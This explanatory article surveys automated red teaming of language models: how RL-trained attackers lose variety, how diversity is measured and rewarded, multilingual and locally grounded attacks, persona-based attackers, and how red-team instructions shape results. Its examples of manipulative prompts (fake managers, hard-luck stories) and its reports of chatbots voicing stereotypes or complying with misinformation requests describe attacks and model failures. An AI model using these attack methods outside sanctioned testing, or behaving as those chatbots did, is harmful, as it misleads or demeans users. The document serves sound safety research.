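A fairer trial would randomly assign testers to work by hand or with automation, so that the more capable ones couldn't all choose the same method. In separate runs, the software would work alone. All would attack the same version of the target, in new scenarios, with the same information about it. Reviewers would check the successes without knowing who or what had produced them.

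Attempts are harder to equalise. If each side were limited to 20 attempts, people could think carefully before every message, but software would lose its main advantage, speed. If each side had one hour, software might make thousands of attempts and a person a few dozen. Neither limit is more correct, so researchers should report how success rises with attempts, time and money.

The cost of finding an attack depends heavily on which expenses the researchers include. The 2025 competition's prize fund comes to about $4.60 for each of its 8,648 successful attacks, but that figure omits the organisers' salaries, the computing and the hours of everyone who won nothing. Training GPT-Red took a great deal of computing power, but OpenAI can spread that expense over every later test. Hiring a good tester for a day could be cheaper than developing an automated attacker for a single small product like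 the shop's chatbot. Developing one makes more financial sense for a company that tests a new model every few weeks.

Because testers differ in skill, the trial should also report separate results for typical testers, the best testers and the whole group, and it should recruit enough experienced people to make the figure for the best testers meaningful. If it pools the successes of 20 people, it should also pool 20 independent runs of the software, because a second run may find what the first one missed.

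This would still measure only how well each side achieves goals that the organisers thought of. A second stage could give both sides the product and a description of its users, but no list of goals, and count the distinct faults that reviewers confirm. In the shop's case, that stage would show whether either side asked the chatbot for another customer's address without being told to.

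## How varied are automated attacks?

Automated attackers tend to become less varied as they become more successful. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model three times against a defender that was also learning. The attacker's first-attempt success rate rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%, but its attacks lost 37% to 39% of their initial variety. A repetitive attacker is a poor test because it exploits one weakness many times and misses the rest. Developers who train a model on its attacks may fix only that weakness.

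### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

Tava's attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It wrote 16 messages for each harmful goal, and training made messages like those with above-average rewards in that group more likely and messages like those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the online shop trains an attacker this way, and four of the 16 messages win a forbidden discount. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If the attacker told a birthday story in three of the successful messages and posed as the manager in the fourth, the birthday story gets three times as much reinforcement as the manager pose. The next batch contains more birthday stories, and their successes reinforce the story further.

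In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause in three more runs. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success on the same goal worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks, which favored repetition. In one run, more than 80% of the attacks eventually began with the same four words. Late in that run, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely abandoned alternatives that worked nearly as well.

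A defender that keeps learning may delay the loss of variety in attacks, but it didn't prevent that loss. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its initial variety against a learning defender and 50% against a fixed one. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. Tava ran each version only once, and the two runs had already diverged before the defender's first update, so chance may explain some of the early gap. GPT-Red's developers used several defenders at once to discourage repetition.

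### Five kinds of variety

Attacks can differ in several ways, and an attacker can be varied in one and repetitive in another.

| What varies | Two attacks on the shop's chatbot that differ in this way |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Could I have half off?" and "Any chance of 50% off?" |
| Method | A birthday story and a message from a fake manager |
| Topic | A request for a discount and a request for another customer's address |
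| Language | The same request in English and in Spanish |
| Length of conversation | A single message and a request that builds up over ten |

In Tava's follow-up, the overlap in three-word phrases between attacks barely changed during training, even though the attacks became more similar in meaning and began to open the same way. A measure based on wording would not have detected this loss of variety. Such measures are common, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, follows earlier studies in using a diversity score that rises as prompts share fewer words.

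### Two ways to measure variety

The first measure is the *average distance between pairs of attacks*. An embedding model turns each attack into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two lists is close to 0 when the texts are alike and grows as they differ. Researchers average this distance over all pairs of attacks. Tava's percentages compare the average before and after training, using attacks on the same goals.

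The second measure is coverage, the number of risk categories that the attacks reach. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts how many of six threat categories a test triggers.

Suppose the shop has ten attacks in two categories, discounts and addresses. The distance between two attacks is 0.1 if they are in the same category and 0.9 if they aren't. Ten attacks make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.

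| Split | Pairs within a category | Pairs across categories | Average distance | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 36 | 9 | (36 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.9) / 45 = 0.26 | 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 20 | 25 | (20 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.9) / 45 = 0.54 | 2 |

Coverage is the same for both splits, but the average distance shows that the first is lopsided.

*ASPIRE* (2026) measures evenness directly with the Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the categories' squared shares. The 9–1 split scores 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, and the 5–5 split scores 0.5. *ASPIRE* calculates evenness separately for the damage an attack does, the method it uses and where the attacker plants the text, so a test could score well on damage and badly on method.

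### What the measures miss

Neither measure reveals a category missing from the list. If nobody at the shop has thought of fraudulent refunds, a test that omits them can still reach every listed category and have a high average distance. Kumar and colleagues' test of two AI agents covers all seven of its risk areas by design, and a risk outside those seven would not lower that coverage.

*AutoPI* (2026) warns that high coverage can also be circular: when the same list is used to generate attacks and to count coverage, a high score may only show that the generator followed the list. As a check, *AutoPI* also measured distances between attacks, after replacing each attack's goal and any names with placeholders so that the distance reflected how the attack worked. It compared attackers using equal numbers of attacks, since a larger collection tends to reach more categories.

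Without such a precaution, the distance between prompts mostly measures differences in topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Two prompts with the same goal and the same method averaged 0.72. Changing only the method lowered the average to 0.65, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. An attacker that uses one method on 50 topics could therefore look more varied than one that uses 50 methods on a single topic.

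The length of attacks also affects the distance between them. Longer attacks tended to be closer together even before Tava's attacker had any training, and training made its attacks longer. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of variety shrank to between 28% and 32%.

An average can also give a less varied collection the higher score. In the shop's 5–5 split, the ten attacks are near-copies of two ideas, yet they score 0.54. Ten different ideas, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, would score 0.50.

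### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to give the attacker a bonus for trying something different:

1. The attacker writes a batch of attacks on one goal.
2. A judge scores how well each attack worked.
3. The training system gives no bonus to attacks that score below a threshold.
4. It compares the remaining attacks with one another and with earlier ones, and gives the most unusual the largest bonuses.
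5. It makes attacks with a high combined reward more likely.

Without the threshold, an attacker could earn bonuses for original nonsense. The harder problem is deciding what counts as different. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two existing methods of training attackers for prompt injection, both of which encourage varied text. An attacker can satisfy this incentive by rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant ones while still using the same trick.

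He and colleagues also found that training a model on the more successful of two automated attackers protected it less against unfamiliar attacks. The first attacker succeeded 69% of the time against a small Qwen model, and the second succeeded 33% of the time. After the model was trained on the first attacker's attacks, 47.5% of the strongest unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it, compared with 27.5% after training on the second's. They attribute the gap partly to a lack of variety in the first attacker's methods, although the two attackers also differed in other ways.

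*CoFiBreak* gives its attacker two kinds of bonus. An AI judge labels the methods in each message, and the attacker earns one bonus for using methods that are rare in the rest of the batch. The other bonus rewards distance in embedding space, which Song and colleagues measure after removing the part of the embedding that identifies the goal. Against three leading models, the attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful methods as its strongest rivals. It had trained only against a small Llama model, yet within ten attempts it succeeded on 71% of AdvBench's goals against Claude Opus 4.6.

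*PIPETTE* breaks successful attacks into reusable components and rewards new successes that the known components can't explain. In one set of tests, AI agents trained on the resulting attacks fell for 0% to 10% of attacks that adapted to their responses. Because He and colleagues also changed how the agents learned from the attacks, this result can't be attributed to the novelty reward alone.

### Keeping the best attack in each cell

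A novelty bonus can still leave whole areas untested. *Quality-diversity search* deals with this by dividing the possible attacks into a grid and keeping the best one found for each cell. The shop's grid might look like this, with scores out of 10:

| | Hard-luck story | Fake manager | Planted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised discount | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Another customer's address | 2 | Empty | 4 |

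The software picks a cell and asks the attacker for an attack that fits it. Judges then score the result and label its risk and method, which may differ from what the software requested. The attack enters the cell that matches those labels if the cell is empty or if it outscores the attack already there. A fake manager's request for an address would therefore enter an empty cell with a score of 3, while a hard-luck plea for a discount with a score of 8 would be discarded if its cell already held a higher-scoring attack. Because attacks compete only within a cell, a high-scoring attack in one cell can't displace a low-scoring attack in another.

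*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used a grid of 14 risks and 11 attack styles, with 154 cells in total. The researchers trained four attacker models and gave each a share of the styles. Against three open models, the attackers filled 96% to 98% of the cells, compared with 74% to 80% for the better of two rival training methods. Much of the gain seems to come from telling an attacker which cell to aim for. Adding that instruction to an earlier, simpler stage of training raised the share of filled cells from 60–73% to 75–83%.

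A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a successful attack, because coverage counts a cell however low its best attack scored. Against Gemma 2 9B, the scores in about 151 filled cells added up to 93.9, an average of 0.62, where 1 means the judge rated the response as certainly unsafe.

The results also depend on the grid. Wang and colleagues took their 14 risks from Llama Guard, which also scored the responses, so a harm that Llama Guard doesn't recognise would have no row in the grid and would probably score low. They had another AI model relabel the attack styles, and their method still outperformed the alternatives. They acknowledge that a different grid could change the scores, but they did not test one.

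A related approach groups similar prompts together during the search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, ran four versions of it ten times each. In every version, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on. One version typically ended with 55 groups and another with two, but their best prompts had the same median score. Versions with more groups did not consistently have more varied top prompts, so counting groups is a poor substitute for measuring variety.

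### Learning which combinations to try

A third remedy starts from a large stock of known ingredients. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. An earlier system, WildTeaming, chose combinations at random, which produces variety but learns nothing from past successes. Adaptive Instruction Composition learns as it goes:

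1. The system draws 500 combinations at random.
2. A small neural network predicts how well each will work and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. The system gives each combination a random score near its prediction, with a wider range when the uncertainty is greater, and picks the highest.
4. The attacker model turns that combination into an attack, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded.
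5. The network learns from the verdict. If the attack succeeded, the system won't use that exact combination again.

The third step balances *exploiting*, which favours combinations similar to past successes, against *exploring*, which tries uncertain ones. Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance of success for one combination with fairly high confidence, and a 30% chance for another with low confidence. The second will sometimes get the higher random score. A single setting controls how often this happens by widening or narrowing the range of the random scores.

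Zymet and colleagues made 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B with each approach, using one request and one tactic at a time:

| Approach | Success rate per attempt | Different requests that succeeded | Average similarity of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.8% | 864 | 0.146 |
| Mostly exploring | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Mostly exploiting | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.240 |

Exploiting produced almost three times as many successes as exploring, but those successes came from fewer distinct requests, which were more alike and were each used about four times on average. Exploring produced more successes than random choice, with almost no loss of variety. A team might prefer to explore if it wants broad training data and to exploit if it is investigating a known weakness.

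Exploiting narrowed the topics of attacks more than their methods. Its successful attacks used 2,933 different tactics, about twice as many as the successful attacks from exploring, so calling exploiting "less diverse" overall would obscure this difference.

The system can only recombine what is in its collection, so it is unlikely to discover a new category of harm. The network also learns from an AI judge, Llama Guard 2, and could learn to repeat combinations that trigger the judge's false alarms. When Zymet and colleagues tested the system on HarmBench with a different judge, it still succeeded on 93.4% of goals against Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for the best rival. But Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out that the system had up to 150 attempts at each goal and the rivals' figures came from earlier publications.

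### Across languages and places

The easiest way to test a model in another language is to translate attacks from English. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that does this throughout a conversation. The attacker writes each message in English, and software translates it for the target and translates the reply back into English. The attacker works in English because it wrote worse messages in other languages.

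*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose tests showed that models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer. Tests using single English messages substantially underestimated the risk.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a newer study of AI agents, found that language made less difference. On a measure of how far an agent went in completing harmful tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% in English and between 44.5% and 47.9% in French, Hindi and Telugu. Planning the attacks in the target's language instead of English changed the scores by at most 2.2 percentage points. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so neither refutes the other.

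Translating a known attack shows whether it still works in another language, but is a poor way to find local harms. *XL-SafetyBench* points out that translated tests keep the harm categories of their English source. Its own test has 25 subcategories for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws. If the shop opened a branch in Mexico, translated attacks could show whether its chatbot refuses discounts when asked in Spanish. They would probably not include a customer who insists on a special price for El Buen Fin, Mexico's annual sales weekend.

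In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) built automated attacks from local material instead. They collected 9,815 fact-checking articles from the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi. Software grouped the false claims into 501 broader stories and mapped the people, places and organisations in each. An attacker model then used each map to write a request for a misleading social media post.

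The people who appeared most often in the American stories didn't overlap with those in the Indian stories, even when both were in English. Within each country, the lists for the two languages overlapped strongly, so location mattered more than language. Translating an American test into Hindi would have missed the people at the centre of India's false stories.

Success rates did not show these differences. GPT-4o complied with 88% to 95% of the requests in every combination of country and language. Across the models tested, however, refused requests often concerned public health in the American sample and religious or ethnic conflict in the Indian one. The models are old by late 2026, so the rates may no longer apply.

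Even the wording of a local attack is hard to reproduce by translation. *Going PLACES* (2026) asked people in the Global South to test image generators in any language, and some mixed languages within a sentence. One Nigerian prompt was in English except for "dabbobi", a local word for animals. Current models often misinterpret such mixtures, and a test written entirely in one language won't include them. Parrish and colleagues avoided machine translation because it can flatten differences in tone and formality. Their Korean team adjusted idioms and honorifics to keep each prompt as hazardous as the original.

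One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. Automation can easily make a test multilingual, but *Anecdoctoring* still relied on local people at several stages. Fact-checkers identified the false claims, and researchers who knew the languages and places reviewed every attack. Cuevas and colleagues think their method could extend to the more than 70 countries with fact-checking data, but adapting it to languages with little written material online would take more work.

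## Can simulated personas replace people with different backgrounds?

Finding people with the right background to write and review attacks takes time and money. A cheaper option is to give an attacker model personas to imitate, such as a retired teacher or a recent immigrant. Personas can make automated attacks more varied and sometimes more successful, but there is much less evidence that these attacks expose the same problems that people with those backgrounds would find.

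### Two points where background might matter

Suppose an older customer tells the online shop's chatbot that the checkout is confusing, and the chatbot suggests asking a grandchild for help. A tester's background can affect whether they think of this test, since a 25-year-old might never think to pose as a 70-year-old. It can also affect whether they recognise the harm, because the 25-year-old might find the reply friendly while a 70-year-old finds it insulting. A list of customers to imitate would help testers think of attacks but not recognise harms.

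Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warn that if red-teaming datasets omit the experiences of LGBTQ+ people, young people and migrants, harms to those groups may go unexamined.

### STAR: matching people to the group under discussion

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested both points in an early experiment at Google. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it break its safety rules. A pool of 286 people, many of whom had also attacked the chatbot, rated the results. All the participants lived in the United States.

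STAR builds each red-teamer's instructions from up to five parameters:

- the rule to break
- how aggressively to try
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
- the topic, which the red-teamer chooses
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, defined by race, gender or both

Software fills in the other values at random, which spreads the attacks over the chosen risks. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters because people have to keep them all in mind, and they note that automated attackers may have a different limit.

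Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the attack targeted a group, the raters normally belonged to it. When their ratings differed by at least two points, a third matched rater read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate rating, a step called *arbitration*. STAR keeps all three ratings, including any minority view.

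The researchers also collected ratings from outsiders and had outsiders carry out about half of the attacks on each group:

| | Members of the group | Outsiders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who said the hate speech rule was broken | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Raters who said the stereotype rule was broken | 44% | 41% | No |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
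| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |

(The paper also reports a combined figure of 39% for outsiders' ratings, which can't be an average of 41% and 41%.)

Background therefore measurably affected whether people recognised hate speech. Members of a group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to be reassured by a disclaimer. But outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark go unchallenged.

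The attack results are weaker evidence about whether background helps people think of attacks. STAR gave every red-teamer a rule to break and a group to target, so outsiders didn't have to think of testing for a particular prejudice themselves. Equal success rates also don't show that the two sets of attacks found the same faults.

Matching people by race or gender is a crude way to find the relevant experience. In STAR, the chatbot's failures on combinations such as race and gender together weren't the sum of its failures on each. People's judgements may depend on combinations too. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people's traits affected their ratings of harm mostly in combination with one another, and did not find race or ethnicity, income or sexual orientation to be significant predictors on their own.

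Some disagreements among STAR's raters had little to do with identity. For example, they disagreed about whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype, which depends partly on how one reads the instructions.

### When red-teamers test for prejudice against themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied a prejudice that foreign testers might not know exists. Many South Koreans look down on people who attended universities outside Seoul, and call those universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word. The prejudice can affect hiring and even marriage. People can easily defend it as a fair judgement of ability, although family wealth and location also influence who gets into a prestigious university.

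The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities who had experienced this prejudice. They excluded seven other applicants who showed possible signs of trauma. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. Participants could use templates for general methods, such as role-play, and judged the results themselves. They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge.

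Several participants based attacks on their own experiences. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping after an interview, and the chatbot added, unprompted, that the candidate looked shabby.

Much of what participants considered harmful was less obvious. They noted 35 cases in which a chatbot's reply assumed that regional universities or their students were inferior, and 27 in which it described real discrimination as a fact without criticising it. Some replies advised people to overcome the discrimination through their own efforts, and an AI judge looking for insults could easily pass a reply like that.

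Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show that outsiders would have missed these problems. One participant argued that people who hadn't experienced the stereotype couldn't ask such deep questions, but nobody tested this claim. Participants also had a reason to count successes generously, since their task was to succeed.

Participants' distress rose during the task (Cohen's *d* = 1.08, considered a large effect), and their negative emotions rose by a similar amount. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. Participants described a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

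Some participants found it painful when their attacks succeeded, because the chatbot seemed to speak for society as a whole. Another, whose attacks all failed, still felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get a chatbot to agree that regional students were inferior. Others found it comforting when a chatbot refused.

Participants nevertheless described benefits in interviews. They felt proud of using a painful experience to protect other people, and they became more critical of what chatbots told them. Most said they would take part again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. However, none of the psychological questionnaires showed an improvement, although participants' individual self-esteem and positive emotions held steady.

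The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from reading attacks on one's own group rather than hateful material in general. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so they don't know how long the distress lasted. To reduce it, they suggest, among other things, rewarding red-teamers for recording good replies as well as bad ones, so that participants can succeed even when the chatbot isn't insulting.

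### How PersonaTeaming uses a persona

If testing for prejudice hurts the people it is meant to protect, that is an obvious reason to have software do it. The 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, uses two types of persona. Expert personas have a profession, skills and often a motive. Ordinary-user personas have everyday habits and personal details such as age, race, religion, politics and wealth.

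The system adds these personas to RainbowPlus, an existing automated attacker that rewrites prompts to fit different risk categories and attack styles:

1. The system takes a harmful request from HarmBench.
2. A person chooses a persona, or an AI model writes a new one to suit the request.
3. If the model has written one, an AI judge scores how well the new persona and the current one fit the request, from 0 to 1. The system keeps the higher scorer, and the new persona wins a tie.
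4. The attacker model rewrites the request as that persona might put it, and the system sends it to the target.

For example, one request was for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. When the attacker model imitated a political strategist, it rewrote this as a request for research that a campaign could interpret selectively.

The researchers tried four handwritten personas and two kinds of generated ones on six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). The results below are averages over the six models. The success rate is per attempt, and the diversity score measures only wording.

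| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without personas | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| With a political strategist | 21.0% | 0.55 |
| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

(The paper's results for individual models imply lower diversity for all four handwritten personas, but in the same order.)

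Expert personas raised the success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. Personas of ordinary users, which come closer to simulating people of different backgrounds, had little effect on that rate, although the generated ones produced the most varied wording.

The experts' advantage may have little to do with their backgrounds. The political strategist's description includes skill at psychological manipulation and spreading misinformation, so it gives the attacker model tactics as well as an identity. The historical revisionist persona helped by setting requests in earlier eras, which RainbowPlus already did without personas. The researchers suggest that motives and goals make attacks more successful, while everyday details make them more diverse. But the stay-at-home mother persona produced less diverse prompts than using no persona.

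Personas also worked less well without RainbowPlus's risk categories and attack styles. Diversity fell to 0.51 for generated experts and 0.54 for generated users, both below the score for RainbowPlus alone. A red team that uses personas therefore still needs to choose which risks to test and which attack methods to try.

These results depend on an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also rewrote the requests and was one of the six target models. All six are old by the standards of late 2026.

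### What practitioners made of it

In another version, people write personas and edit the resulting prompts. Eleven industry practitioners attacked by hand, then with fixed risk categories, and finally with this version.

All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their hobbies. When they invented other people, they focused on skills and expertise. Some were more willing to pursue harmful content through an invented character, and one said that writing "I" felt "too close". The prompts generated from their own personas surprised all of them. For instance, a product designer's persona led to a prompt that complained about time spent on accessibility and requested a speech against disabled people's needs, and the attack succeeded.

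Practitioners found the persona-based prompts more natural than those based on fixed categories. But they broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't aim to replace human red-teamers. One pointed out that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members speaking for themselves. Two thought it could be a cheap alternative when no human testers were available.

People who edited the generated prompts more often had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Human revision may matter more than the number of personas, or people who made more edits may just have had more chances to succeed. The study had 11 participants, too few to distinguish between these explanations. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after practising with the other methods, so their preference for it could partly reflect experience.

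### Can the imitation be trusted?

The case for replacing people with simulated personas is strongest where testing hurts the people who do it. A model can imitate a thousand students from regional universities for very little money and without distressing any real students. A successful attack also reveals a fault in the chatbot even if the persona is unrealistic, as when a caricature of a stay-at-home mother gets it to give dangerous advice.

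Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. PersonaTeaming says identity-based personas are meant to check that a model is safe for all the people it serves, such as rural retirees and non-native English speakers. But if a persona writes the way outsiders imagine a rural retiree writes, a failed attack may reveal little about how the model treats real rural retirees.

Language models asked to portray a member of a group tend to answer more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another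 group would. The study then measured which set of answers the models' responses resembled more.

On many questions, the personas' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. When asked what life is like for the group, personas with impaired vision were closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, and non-binary personas in 16. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and was asked about immigration, it dwelt on being unable to see crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to training data, because text that mentions a group's identity often comes from outsiders. Training also favours the most likely answer, which hides differences within a group. Giving the persona a name associated with a group, instead of a label such as "Black man", reduced the problem for some personas but didn't remove it.

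The pattern disappeared when the task was to judge whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. This is mildly reassuring about using personas as judges, but it also leaves less reason to use them. If ratings barely change with a persona's identity, personas can't reproduce the gap that STAR found between group members and outsiders on hate speech.

Those four models date from 2023, but newer work has similar findings. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with American respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey. Opinions on different issues were more closely linked among the personas than among real people, and demographic traits accounted for much more of that link. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), personas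 based on religion, gender and politics in Bangladesh did much worse than human respondents, and raters found them less credible and less empathetic.

Automatically generated personas can also reflect prejudice. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers had models invent people to match personality test results. When the researchers raised the scores for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and lack of empathy, several models produced far more LGBTQ+ and non-binary people. PersonaTeaming asks a model to invent people who would be good at producing harmful prompts, which could produce the same prejudice. Its developers warn against treating marginalised identities as convenient ways to attack a model, and recommend reporting the personas that failed to elicit harm as well as those that succeeded.

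### Using personas to prompt people

PersonaTeaming argues that a persona can give a human tester ideas, but doesn't claim that it can replace the person it depicts. Several practitioners valued suggestions they had no intention of following, because these got them out of repetitive habits. A persona can therefore be useful for this purpose even if it is unrealistic.

This approach works well for thinking of attacks, but only partly for recognising harm. If the tester who edits a persona's prompts is also an outsider to the group, the model and the tester may both treat a stereotype in the prompt as realistic. The developers therefore recommend that, for high-stakes subjects, someone from the community review the persona or help write it. They also recommend describing people's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of traits that their group supposedly shares.

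Involving community members means exposing some of them to harmful material again, though perhaps to less of it. The shop could use software to simulate hundreds of messages from older customers, then ask a few older people to correct the personas and review a sample of the chatbot's replies. No one has tested whether this would distress them less than writing the attacks themselves.

### What a direct comparison would need

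A direct comparison would give the same chatbot to members of a group, outsiders and personas of that group. The outsiders are essential, because without them researchers couldn't tell whether a persona does any better than an ordinary person guessing. Each existing study has only some of the pieces:

| Study | Members of the group | Outsiders | Personas | Red teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
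| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *PersonaTeaming* | No matched group | No matched group | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A brief search found no study that fills all four columns, although one may exist. The 2025 version of *PersonaTeaming* states that the method isn't designed to reproduce the strategies that real red-teamers with those identities would use.

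To test whether background helps people think of attacks, researchers would have to let red teamers choose which harm to target, which STAR didn't do, and count the faults that only members of the group found. A persona could match the members' success rate and still miss all of those faults. Members could also judge whether each prompt sounded like something a person in their group would write, without being told who wrote it.

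To test recognition, the people and the personas would rate the same replies. Comparing average ratings wouldn't be enough, because members of a group disagree. If half of the older customers find the grandchild remark insulting and half find it kind, personas that all call it mildly rude would match the average rating without matching any customer's opinion.

The comparison should also measure how much the work distresses people, using questionnaires like those Kim and colleagues used and repeating them weeks later. Some participants should try to make a chatbot express prejudice against their own group, and others against a different group. That would show how much of the distress comes from belonging to the targeted group, and so how much of it using personas could prevent.

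## What do people still decide when red teaming is automated?

When red teaming is automated, people still decide what to tell the attacker, what it may access, which results to believe and what to do about them. A poorly written instruction affects every later attack, and a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a finding can waste a good test.

### Writing the instructions

In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the instructions differ in thirteen ways:

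| What varies | At one end | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour | One named area, such as medicine |
| Length | A single line | Several hundred words |
| Examples | None | Complete worked attacks |
| Definition of harm | None | Many categories, each with criteria |
| Expertise | None needed | Licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chatbot in a chat window | An AI agent reached through its programming interface |
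| Rules of conduct | Explicit limits and forbidden actions | An order to ignore ethical constraints |
| Roles | Attacking only | Separate attackers, judges and reporters |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label afterwards | A score that guides the next attack |
| Form of the findings | Free | A fixed template |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | Two weeks |
| Timing | Everyone works together | The software runs unattended |
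| Incentive | Pay or prizes | An appeal to help make AI safe |

Two teams can test the same system for the same harm with instructions that have almost nothing in common. Human red teamers often get a list of things they mustn't do, while AI agents are often told that no legal or ethical rules bind them, probably because the model might otherwise refuse to attack.

The researchers measured the effect of instructions using those from five real red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each one to name a different risk. The risks covered three areas, loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm, each named at three levels of detail. Physical harm, for example, was narrowed to loss of life and then to directions for making the poison ricin.

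This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined each attack against each of five open models, for a total of 22,500 refined attacks. An AI judge then scored the 20,812 usable responses.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate per attack | Did the researchers vary it deliberately? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% | Yes |
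| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% | No |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% | No |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% | No |

The wording of the risk is the only property in the table that the researchers assigned, and its effect varied by risk area. Going from the broadest to the most specific wording lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm, but raised it from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm. Narrowing the risk also changed the subject. The narrower versions of "autonomy" were about copyright, and the narrowest asked for a long passage from a novel. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of more specific wording from the effect of a different subject.

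The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because both came with the original instructions. Only Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's instructions contained examples, and only Meta's and the AI Security Institute's defined harm. Each comparison is therefore between two organisations' instructions and those of the other three, which differ in many other ways. Meta's told people to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under about 30 words, and some of the opening attacks the model wrote from them were as mild as "I'm feeling really maxed out." Rules like these could lower the success rate even if the definitions had no effect. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may trigger refusals, but acknowledge that other differences between the five original sets of instructions could be responsible.

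In their statistical model, the four properties in the table account for only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. Adding the target, the area of risk and the original exercise raises this to about 10%.

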